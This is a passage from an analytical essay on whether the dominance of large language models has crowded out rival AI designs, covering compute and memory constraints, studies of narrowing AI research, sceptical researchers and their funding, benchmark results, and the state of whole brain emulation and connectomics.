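When suppliers cannot expand quickly, a rival may be unable to get equipment even if it has the money. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and placed next to the processor. According to the manufacturer Micron, making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply larger customers. Even rival designs that run on ordinary computers therefore compete with the AI boom for memory.

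Electricity becomes a constraint only at large scale. A university group can run eight graphics chips in an ordinary server room. A hundred thousand H100 chips, with their cooling and other equipment, draw roughly 140 megawatts, and very few sites can supply that much at short notice. Large language models' demand for power crowds out early experiments with alternatives only mildly, but it severely limits a team that wants to test its design at the size of the leading models.

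### The problem of scale

That last test matters if a design is better only when it is very large. As a hypothetical example, let C be the computing power used to train a model, in units of 10^18 operations. The incumbent's excess error, meaning the part of its error that more computing could remove, is C^−0.05. The rival's starts 1.5 times higher but falls faster, as 1.5 × C^−0.07.

The two errors are equal when C^0.02 = 1.5, which gives C = 1.5^50, or about 6 × 10^8. Since each unit is 10^18 operations, the curves cross at about 6 × 10^26 operations.

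| Operations used in training | Rival's excess error compared with the incumbent's | Computing the rival uses, compared with an incumbent that has the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 50% higher | 3,300 times as much |
| 10^21 | 31% higher | 210 times as much |
| 10^24 | 14% higher | 13 times as much |
| 10^26 | 4% higher | 2.1 times as much |
| 6 × 10^26 | Equal | The same |

The crossing point is about the size of the largest training runs with public estimates. If an H100 achieves 40% of its maximum matrix speed and rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size would cost about $900 million and keep 100,000 chips busy for six months. A run of 10^24 operations would cost only $1.4 million, but at that scale the incumbent could match the rival's result for a thirteenth of the price. A company that compared only the models' performance would therefore reject the rival in every test it could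 easily afford.

A more careful company would also compare the slopes of the two curves. Between 10^18 and 10^21 operations, the rival's excess error falls by 38% and the incumbent's by 29%. At the same prices, a run of 10^21 operations costs about $1,400, so a university group could afford dozens. A rival with a steeper curve can therefore attract money long before it overtakes the incumbent, and its backers can fund larger runs in stages, stopping if the curve flattens. Its developers may also improve the design along the way. If they cut the initial handicap from 1.5 to 1.25, the curves would cross at about 7 × 10^22 operations, a run costing about $100,000.

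But a small error in measuring the slope moves the crossing point a long way. If the rival's exponent is 0.065 instead of 0.07, the crossing point rises to about 5 × 10^29 operations, almost a thousand times more. Investors would also have to believe that a trend measured in small runs would continue for several more orders of magnitude.

Designs whose error falls faster with scale may be uncommon. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that better designs lowered the error curve without changing its slope. If that were always true, the curves would never cross, and small tests would be enough to pick the best design. But in 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google found that some designs scale differently, and that the best one at a small size is not always the best at a larger size. Small tests can therefore underrate some rivals, but most designs that do badly in them probably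 would not do better at larger sizes.

### Two arguments that the field is stuck

Fishman and Hancox-Li combine several of these obstacles into an argument about the choice Cowan's planner faced between exploiting a familiar method and exploring others. Each year of work on neural networks adds to the tools, skills and published results for them, so exploiting them gets easier while exploring other methods remains as hard as before. Fishman and Hancox-Li consider switching extremely difficult and the path that led to this situation partly arbitrary. They conclude that the only way to know whether another approach would be better is to invest a similar amount of time and energy in it.

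A funder needs less certainty than that conclusion implies, because a cheap test that shows promising improvement with scale can justify a larger one. Recent history also suggests that a new design can replace an established one despite the difficulty of switching. In 2017 recurrent networks were the standard for language and had more software and trained specialists than transformers, but transformers replaced them within a few years. Transformers had the great advantage of suiting the chips that researchers already used.

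In the preprint *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Seol (2026) calls current AI a structural monoculture. Developers turn text, images and sound into tokens and pass them all through the same repeated block, whereas brain areas that do different jobs have differently built layers of cells. Many large models send each token to a few of many "expert" sub-networks, but Seol does not count this as real diversity because the experts all have the same structure. Seol blames this uniformity on the economics of graphics chips and proposes a system of differently built modules for vision, hearing, memory and control.

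Seol concedes that the influence of hardware does not prove any alternative superior. The strongest evidence in the preprint comes from image recognition, where convolutional networks learn from fewer examples than transformers because they treat neighbouring parts of an image as related from the start, while transformers have to learn this. With enough images, however, transformers can match or overtake them, so built-in structure helps most when data are scarce. The comparison with the brain is less persuasive, because brains evolved under tight energy limits that need not apply to a data centre.

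### How transformers absorb rival ideas

A rival idea can also succeed without replacing the transformer if developers add it to their existing models, as they have done with state-space layers, the kind that Mamba uses. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows as the text gets longer. A state-space layer instead updates a fixed-size summary with each token, so the work per token stays constant, but the summary can lose details that matter later.

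Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA compared state-space models with transformers in 2024, using models with 8 billion weights and the same training data. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to retrieve exact details, such as a number from a phone book. The team also built a hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks they tested, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted it could generate text up to eight times as fast.

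Commercial developers soon adopted similar mixtures. In autumn 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which use full attention in about one layer in four and layers related to state-space layers in the rest. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear cut the memory needed to keep track of a text by up to 75% and generated output up to six times as fast when the text was a million tokens long.

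An ordinary LLM produces one token at a time, whereas a diffusion language model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and fills in many tokens at once over several rounds. Google reported in May 2025 that its experimental Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens a second. It scored 89.6% on a common programming test, close to the 90.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, but 40.4% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with Flash-Lite's 56.5%. Diffusion models can still use the transformer, as does LLaDA, an 8-billion-weight diffusion model that Chinese researchers published the same year.

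These hybrids are good evidence against strong lock-in among closely related designs. Companies with large investments in transformers replaced most of their attention layers within two years of Mamba's publication, because doing so saved memory and time and they could keep using the same chips. Hybrids can still hurt the backers of pure state-space models, since a customer who can get most of Mamba's speed in a hybrid has less reason to buy a pure model.

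Developers can adopt only ideas that their hardware runs well, and they sometimes change an idea to suit the hardware. The first version of Mamba relied on a calculation that made little use of chips' matrix multiplication units. In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, which restricts the design slightly so that most of the computation can be done as matrix multiplication, and its core layer ran two to eight times as fast. Clockless and analogue chips do not allow such a compromise, because a company cannot try them one layer at a time on the machines it already owns. They have to offer a large enough improvement to justify the cost of new hardware and new software together.

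## Has AI research narrowed, and who still works on alternatives?

If these obstacles steer researchers away from rival designs, the papers they publish should show it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) is the best-known attempt to check. It first appeared in 2020, when people worried less about LLMs than about deep learning in general displacing other methods.

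The researchers downloaded 1.84 million articles from arXiv, a public repository where scientists post papers before peer review. To find the AI articles, they started with about 89,000 in arXiv's four core AI categories, listed the terms typical of them, and searched other fields for articles that used those terms unusually often. They then used a program to group words that tend to occur together into topics, and kept 557 of the topics.

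### Three measures of diversity

Klinger and colleagues measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance is how evenly papers are spread across topics.
- Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. Two topics are far apart if few papers combine them.
- The Rao-Stirling index uses both. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their two shares of the field by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

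Suppose a field has only two topics, neural networks and logic, at a distance of 1. If each has half the papers, the Rao-Stirling index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If 90% of the papers are on neural networks, the index falls to 0.09. Weitzman's measure is the same in both cases because someone still works on logic. Weitzman's measure therefore shows whether neglected ideas survive, as neural networks did in the 1970s, while the other two measures show how much attention they get.

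Two measures of diversity, balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A third, Weitzman's measure, rose earlier and more smoothly. The researchers repeated the analysis using a different way of finding AI papers, a different topic model, and an equal number of papers from each year. The pattern mostly held, though in some versions diversity fell at the end. Their main finding was therefore that AI research had stopped diversifying, which is a weaker claim than that its diversity had clearly declined. Part of the earlier rise may reflect changes in who used the repository, since 94% of its AI papers date from after 2012 and more subfields probably began using it as it grew.

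In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about language, computer vision and graphics chips, and less about symbolic methods, health and ethics. The difference was weaker when the researchers compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each published. Of 18 estimates, 15 suggested that companies were narrower, but only five were statistically significant. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft, so narrowness may have as much to do with being at the front of the field as with being a company.

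Industry now plays a large part in AI research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites findings that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry and that companies produced all ten of the largest models in 2023.

### What later studies found

Later studies mostly find that research has narrowed, but they disagree about when this started. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals, published between 1990 and 2021, into 150 topics. They measured how unevenly the papers were spread across topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics have the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one topic has nearly all of them. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose, and they suggest that deep learning had begun to overshadow other topics.

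In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) date the narrowing to 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They took the ten most distinctive words from each of 7.2 million computer science abstracts and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the words' frequencies were. The coefficient was flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. Growth alone can raise the coefficient, because a growing field adds rare words, but computer science also grew before 2017 while the coefficient stayed flat.

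*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full texts of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. It measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between them, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share no terms. The average distance barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line, and slightly more slowly after 2021, so the decline began before chatbots became popular and did not speed up when they did.

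Some of this decline may be due to formatting. Biomedical papers also seemed to become more alike, but most of that effect disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles. They show no such correction for computer science, where papers have also become more standardised. The share of papers with a "Related Work" section rose from 32% to 66% over the same decade.

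*Paper Espresso* (2026) found no narrowing. It sorted 13,388 papers into 6,673 detailed topics and found that their diversity stayed flat, equivalent to about 240 equally popular topics. But five broader topics covered more than 56% of the papers. Detailed labels can miss this kind of concentration, because studying LLMs from hundreds of angles would count as hundreds of topics.

Topic counts are an indirect measure of how many AI designs researchers are exploring. A transformer that reads medical scans and one that drafts contracts would count as different topics but use the same basic design. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) comes closer to measuring approaches. It used papers from ICLR, a conference founded around deep learning, to represent deep learning, and measured how similar other papers were to them up to 2022. Papers at the two other leading machine-learning conferences,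 NeurIPS and ICML, became more like ICLR's, while papers from the rest of machine learning became less like them.

### A smaller share of a larger field

A method's share of AI research can shrink even if no researchers leave it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had "language model" among their keywords until 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of that year's total. Because the conferences more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers without that keyword also rose, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, kept growing steadily.

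Many of those 16,100 papers must also be about LLMs or other transformers but use different keywords, so the count overstates how much work goes into alternatives. But nothing in it suggests that research outside LLMs has shrunk in absolute terms. If LLMs have crowded out rival designs, they have probably done so by attracting most newcomers.

Lu and colleagues identified 918,862 occasions on which an established computer scientist changed subfield, and 54% of these moves ended in AI. The other 46% ended in systems or theory, and many of those researchers may have been leaving AI, so AI's net gain could be as small as 70,000 moves. Lu and colleagues also treat AI as one subfield, so their data cannot show whether anyone left symbolic AI for LLMs.

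Lu and colleagues have a deeper worry, that a successful method uses up the ideas from which researchers would build its successor. They treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea, and counted it as active from when it became common enough until it had gone unused for three years. The number of active ideas in AI rose after the breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017, then fell each time, more steeply the second time. It has started to turn downwards again since LLMs took off, although they accept that it is too early to be sure. Nouns are a rough substitute for ideas, because an old technique can survive under a new name. It is also hard to tell from word counts whether the missing ideas were promising or had failed.

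### Researchers who say LLMs have starved other work

Several well-known researchers are convinced that LLMs have held back alternatives, and most of them have a stake in an alternative. François Chollet, then at Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He blamed it for ending the open publication of leading research and for drawing everyone to LLMs. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes his complaint that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chollet had designed a reasoning test on which LLMs did badly, and was launching a prize for beating it. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* notes that he later left Google to found an AI company.

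Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said much the same in a November 2025 interview with Patel. According to the subtitles in a still that Kellogg (2025) posted, he said that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone started to do the same thing. His company has raised $3 billion on the promise of new research, so he gains if investors think ideas matter more than size. But he also helped lead the scaling at OpenAI, and his objection to LLMs is fairly limited. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he finds their ability to generalise inadequate and suspects that the cause is how companies train them or choose their data.

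Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further on the same podcast in September 2025. He argued that LLMs learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn from the consequences of its own actions. This is a criticism of the method, and offers little evidence about whether LLMs have taken resources from other approaches. It also favours reinforcement learning, which Sutton has spent his career on, although AI companies now use it to train LLMs.

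Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). In January 2026 he complained that a herd effect in Silicon Valley left little room for approaches he considered more promising in the long term. AMI is developing world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change without predicting every word or pixel.

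These researchers know the field well, and some gave up senior jobs to act on their views. They can describe what their colleagues chose to work on, but not what those colleagues would have done if LLMs had failed. Some might have left AI altogether.

Many less famous researchers share the technical doubts. In a survey of 475 respondents published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Respondents could give that answer because they think LLMs are a dead end, or because they expect LLMs to reach AGI only with other improvements, such as a better memory. No major laboratory relies on scale alone either.

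### How much money rival laboratories have raised

Investors have given large sums to a few of the sceptics. AMI announced a first round of about $1 billion in March 2026. David Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, reportedly raised about as much for Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing reinforcement learning. Unconventional AI, which is designing chips that compute with the physical behaviour of their circuits, raised $475 million in December 2025. Including Sutskever's $3 billion, these sums total about $5.5 billion, which is what the four big technology firms spent on equipment and buildings every two and a half days in the third quarter of 2026.

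This comparison makes the rivals look poorer than they are, because much of the big firms' equipment serves customers, while a young laboratory can put nearly everything into research. Sutskever made this argument to Patel and, according to Kellogg's notes, also asked whether someone doing something really different needs the largest possible scale to prove it. At the prices used earlier for H100 chips, $1 billion would buy about 700 training runs of 10^24 operations, which is plenty for testing ideas, but only one run of 6 × 10^26 operations, the size at which the hypothetical rival in the earlier example caught up.

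These funding rounds are evidence against a general shortage of money for alternatives. However, Sutskever, LeCun and Silver had all held senior posts at leading AI companies, and an unknown researcher with an equally good idea could not raise a billion dollars. The AI boom probably also made investors more willing to back the three of them.

### Does China have a wider portfolio?

Hannas and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argue that the United States has bet on LLMs while China also funds other approaches. If they are right, the United States could become locked in to LLMs without the rest of the world doing the same.

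Their evidence consists of government plans, published papers and statements by leading scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's progress on LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Huang Tiejun, the founder of another Beijing institute, lists three paths to general AI: models trained on big data, "embodied" systems such as robots that learn by acting in the world, and brain emulation. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for exploring new paths, including brain-inspired ones, but this was one of five items in that section of its plan, and the other four concerned large models.

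The CSET team searched in Chinese and English for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and LLMs. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the remaining 63. Many of the 24 are about improving LLMs or testing their weaknesses. Only a few develop something very different, such as networks of spiking neurons or a chip that computes with light.

The CSET team's search of Chinese papers shows that Chinese researchers know the weaknesses of LLMs and that some are working on alternatives. It can't show that China's portfolio is wider than America's, because the team didn't run the same search on American papers or add up either country's spending. Zhou and colleagues, whose data end in 2021, found the opposite in AI research generally, with American papers specialising in a diverse set of topics and China's strengths mostly in computer vision and classical statistical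 methods. The CSET team recommends American government funding for alternatives, and one of its members works on neuromorphic AI.

China's position may have changed since the study appeared in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an LLM that competed with leading American models, and LLMs have been China's most visible AI successes since. Zhipu, an LLM company founded by one of the scientists quoted in the study, raised more than $500 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But the state still supports other routes. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan named embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future.

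### Is the leading route a dead end?

The neglect of alternatives would matter most if LLMs could never reach AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) repeats LeCun's argument that LLMs have a basic flaw: they build on their own earlier output, so their errors should compound as an answer gets longer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer and the model could never recover, it would get about 37% of 1,000-token answers right, but only about 0.0045% of 10,000-token answers.

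LLMs now complete some tasks that require far more text than that and would take a person a working week, so their errors cannot be compounding in this way. This is probably because models can detect a mistake and go back. The argument may still apply to tasks where a model gets no sign that it has gone wrong.

Chollet offered a better test by saying in advance what would change his mind. He told Patel that he would consider any technique to be on the path to AGI if it could adapt to novelty on the fly and pick up new skills efficiently. His own benchmark, ARC-AGI, measures this. In the original version, test-takers see a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but they must discover the aim as well as the rules.

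Scores published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, at first supported the sceptics. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original puzzles but only 0.37% on the new games. This is roughly what one would expect if progress came from the superficial, brittle fixes that Chollet complained of in a 2024 talk. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on the games in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with extra software, partly designed by OpenAI, that helps a model keep track of a long game, but the foundation uses the 63% score to compare it with other models.

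These results are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot cope with novelty. They are weaker evidence that LLMs will reach AGI, because companies can train for a type of test once they have seen it, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Open-ended research is harder for LLMs. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

LLMs have also changed since Chollet and Sutton made their criticisms. They now learn partly by reinforcement and may reason at length before answering. A sceptic can say that this confirms the need for new ideas, and a supporter can say that LLMs remained the leading route as developers added those ideas. Both are right, but only the supporter's point bears on whether the early choice of LLMs was a mistake.

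### How far off would a new paradigm be?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. Most sceptics do not want to start from scratch. LeCun, for example, expects to keep deep learning and replace the LLM, so the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer.

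Alexander estimates the wait for the next breakthrough with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable breakthrough was t years ago, one way to make this exact is to set the chance of waiting at least s more years at t ÷ (t + s). The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of waiting at least three more years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a comparable breakthrough within three years. The table gives Alexander's two cases and adds a third, which uses his date of 1967 for neural networks with several layers.

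| Last comparable breakthrough | Years since | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance of another within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

He expects the real wait to be shorter, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also does not think a new design would need another five years to mature, as the transformer did before ChatGPT, because most of that time went on building up computing power, which companies now have. Companies have little reason to pursue a new paradigm, he says, while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume.

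The simplest objection is in the third row of the table. The estimate depends almost entirely on how deep the missing idea is, and we cannot infer that from Lindy's law. AGI might also need more than one advance. If it needs two, and each independently has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

Alexander's use of Lindy's law, which projects the past rate of breakthroughs forward, is also in tension with his claim that companies will avoid new paradigms for as long as LLMs keep improving. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly argues that the current paradigm has a large advantage in expertise and capital, and that continued progress will weaken the incentive to fund alternatives, which are riskier and slower to pay off. Growth in the number of researchers may do little to bring a new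 paradigm closer if nearly all of them work on LLMs. However, university groups and companies such as AMI are already working on alternatives while LLMs are still improving, and the DeepMind paper predicts more interest in alternatives that could deliver the same improvements more cheaply.

His claim that companies could scale up a new design quickly is plausible for one that runs on graphics chips, as LeCun's does. It would fail for a clockless or analogue design, which needs new hardware. The expectation of only a few months' confusion also depends on someone having already developed the right proposal far enough for it to show promise in small trials.

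If progress on LLMs stalled, the big technology firms might cut their budgets just when they needed to look for a new approach. But the data centres would still exist, and if demand for LLMs fell, small teams with other ideas could rent the chips cheaply.

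## Does AI's lead help or hinder whole brain emulation?

AI's lead has so far helped whole brain emulation, mostly with tracing neurons through images of brain tissue. Software can now do this with a small fraction of the human labour that experts expected in 2023. Photographing the tissue, recording living neurons and finding out how a brain changes as it learns are all still slow, and AI helps much less with them.

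*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the right outputs for the same internal reasons as the original, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. An LLM trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

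Researchers published the first connectome in 1986, for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. They have since mapped the brains of adult fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain (70 million neurons) or a human one (86 billion).

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. It put the cost at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, now thinks that about five years and $100 million would be enough. That is probably the optimistic end of his range, because he also estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions and each further one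 in the tens of millions. He credits the lower cost to three advances: a way of swelling brain tissue, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google.

### Preserving and imaging the tissue

The standard method uses electron microscopes to photograph brain slices tens of nanometres thick. Under the Wellcome plan, 20 of these microscopes would run continuously for about five years.

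*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder, estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. Djbinder relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for both the rough calculations and the writing, so the post's numbers are good to an order of magnitude at best.

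Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many parts of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, are 10 or 20 times smaller. Technicians therefore soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. If the tissue swells to 20 times its original width, two points 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can distinguish. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025), Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues used a method of this kind, called LICONN, to reconstruct connections between neurons.

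LICONN images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year per microscope. Imaging a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 75 microscopes five years. That is nearly four times as many microscopes as in the Wellcome plan, but each light microscope costs a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas an electron microscope for this work can cost up to $10 million. The 75 light microscopes might cost $20–30 million, which makes Schons's figure for the mouse easier to believe.

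Scanning a human brain at the same speed would take 900,000 microscope-years. Some newer light microscopes scan 56 times as fast, but their images are not yet sharp enough to trace every connection. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's sharpness, the work would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion. Finishing in a year would still take 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers.

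AI might help design better gels and run the robots that handle the tissue, but it cannot make a gel set or a stain soak in much faster. According to djbinder, the chemical steps take at least several weeks, however many machines work in parallel. Beyond that, the speed of imaging depends mainly on how many microscopes someone is willing to buy, so relieving this bottleneck requires direct spending, and AI's spillovers would help little.

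Imaging also destroys the brain. If a team later finds that it failed to record an important protein, it cannot rescan that brain. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but not which receptor proteins sit at a synapse. Antibody stains on expanded tissue can show four to six kinds of protein at a time, and each further round of staining adds time and cost.

### Tracing the neurons

Tracing software follows each neuron from slice to slice, but it can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge two separate neurons into one. Schons reports that correcting a fly neuron takes a proofreader 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

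*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 expert proofreaders worked over three years on the complete map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, for a total of about 44 person-years. That is roughly half an hour for each of the 166,000 neurons.

PATHFINDER, which Google released in May 2025, automates much of the checking. It divides the image into fragments of neurons and finds possible ways to join them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-verified neurons then assesses whether each joined shape looks like a real neuron. The system rejects implausible shapes that human proofreaders would otherwise have to catch.

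In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, in one sample of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier system. From this they calculate that human proofreading of a whole mouse brain could go up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates. Schons credits PATHFINDER with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold, but the 84 is a best case, extrapolated from a small sample and measured against a forecast, and no one has yet proofread a mouse brain at either speed.

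If the full 84-fold saving applied to the Wellcome estimate, proofreading would cost $83–250 million, about as much as the imaging. The total with electron microscopes would be roughly $280–550 million. So PATHFINDER alone could make a mouse connectome affordable for a large research programme, but Schons's $100 million figure also depends on cheaper imaging.

A later result from Google can be used to check these figures. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which reduced its errors by 4.4%. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years. Multiplying by 84 gives 300,000 person-years without PATHFINDER, and the Wellcome budget would then come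 to between $23,000 and $70,000 per person-year. Those are plausible wages, so Google's and Wellcome's figures are at least consistent.

A team of 500 proofreaders could do 3,600 person-years of work in about seven years, but a human brain would take far more work. Experts who corrected a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and djbinder calculates that a whole brain would take 300 billion hours at that rate. Even an 84-fold saving would leave about 1.8 million person-years of work, so a human connectome needs software whose output people hardly ever have to check.

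Schons writes that many experts expect to solve proofreading soon, but it was still holding researchers back in 2026. Januszewski and Rieger describe complete maps of mammal brains as "far out of reach" and human checking as the slowest step. In *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (2026), Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues call proofreading the dominant cost and offer a way to save labour by stopping sooner. As proofreaders correct a map, certain measures of the whole network settle predictably, so a team can estimate when further corrections will make little difference.

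Other groups are automating the corrections. At the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) proposed another system for this in *Autoproof*. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue and trained a single model on all of them. According to a summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the model has human-level accuracy. But a large map requires a huge number of decisions. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made more than a million edits to a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex by September 2024, and that some cells were still much more complete than others.

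Tracing would almost certainly be further behind without the progress in AI, though only some of that progress came from LLMs. Google's connectomics team started more than a decade ago, before LLMs took off, and PATHFINDER is a specialised system for images. But Brown and colleagues used a vision transformer, which adapts the design behind LLMs to images, and the artificial neurons came from a type of generative model related to image generators.

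The coloured labels address the same problem without better AI. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gets each neuron to produce its own combination of proteins, which stains then reveal as a distinctive colour. Software can follow a coloured neuron far more easily than a grey one among thousands of others. But the neurons must be alive to make the proteins, so scientists have to treat the animal before it dies. That is practical with laboratory mice but would be very hard to justify in a person, which makes AI tracing more important for human brains than for mouse brains.

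### Recording activity

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each one responds to its inputs. To find out, researchers record neurons in a living animal, then adjust a model of the brain until its neurons fire the same way. The best data come from recording an animal and then mapping the same animal's brain after its death.

Nobody has recorded every neuron in an adult animal's brain at once. Even in *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that is free to move, because it twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Critics often point out that nobody has emulated this worm, although its connectome has been available for 40 years. Schons answers that these recording problems are a large part of the reason. If he is right, the failure is good evidence that emulation requires more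 than a connectome, but it does little to show that emulation is impossible.

Current methods are far from recording all the activity in a mouse or human brain. Microscopes can now record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second in all. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain needs 200 readings a second from each of its 70 million neurons. That is 14 billion readings a second, 700 times the current rate. A human brain would need 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times the current rate.

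Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate, grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. At that pace, researchers would have enough capacity for the mouse brain in about 24 years and the human brain in about 50. The pace may not last, because light scatters in brain tissue and current optical methods can image single cells only about a millimetre deep. Electrodes reach deeper but damage the tissue they pass through.

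AI could make much of the recording of neural activity unnecessary. If software could predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins, researchers could infer that behavior from dead tissue, which they can scan in ever larger amounts. Schons calls this approach promising but speculative, and is surprised that so few people are working on it. The software would need to learn from many brains that researchers have both recorded and mapped, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired datasets as exceptionally rare.

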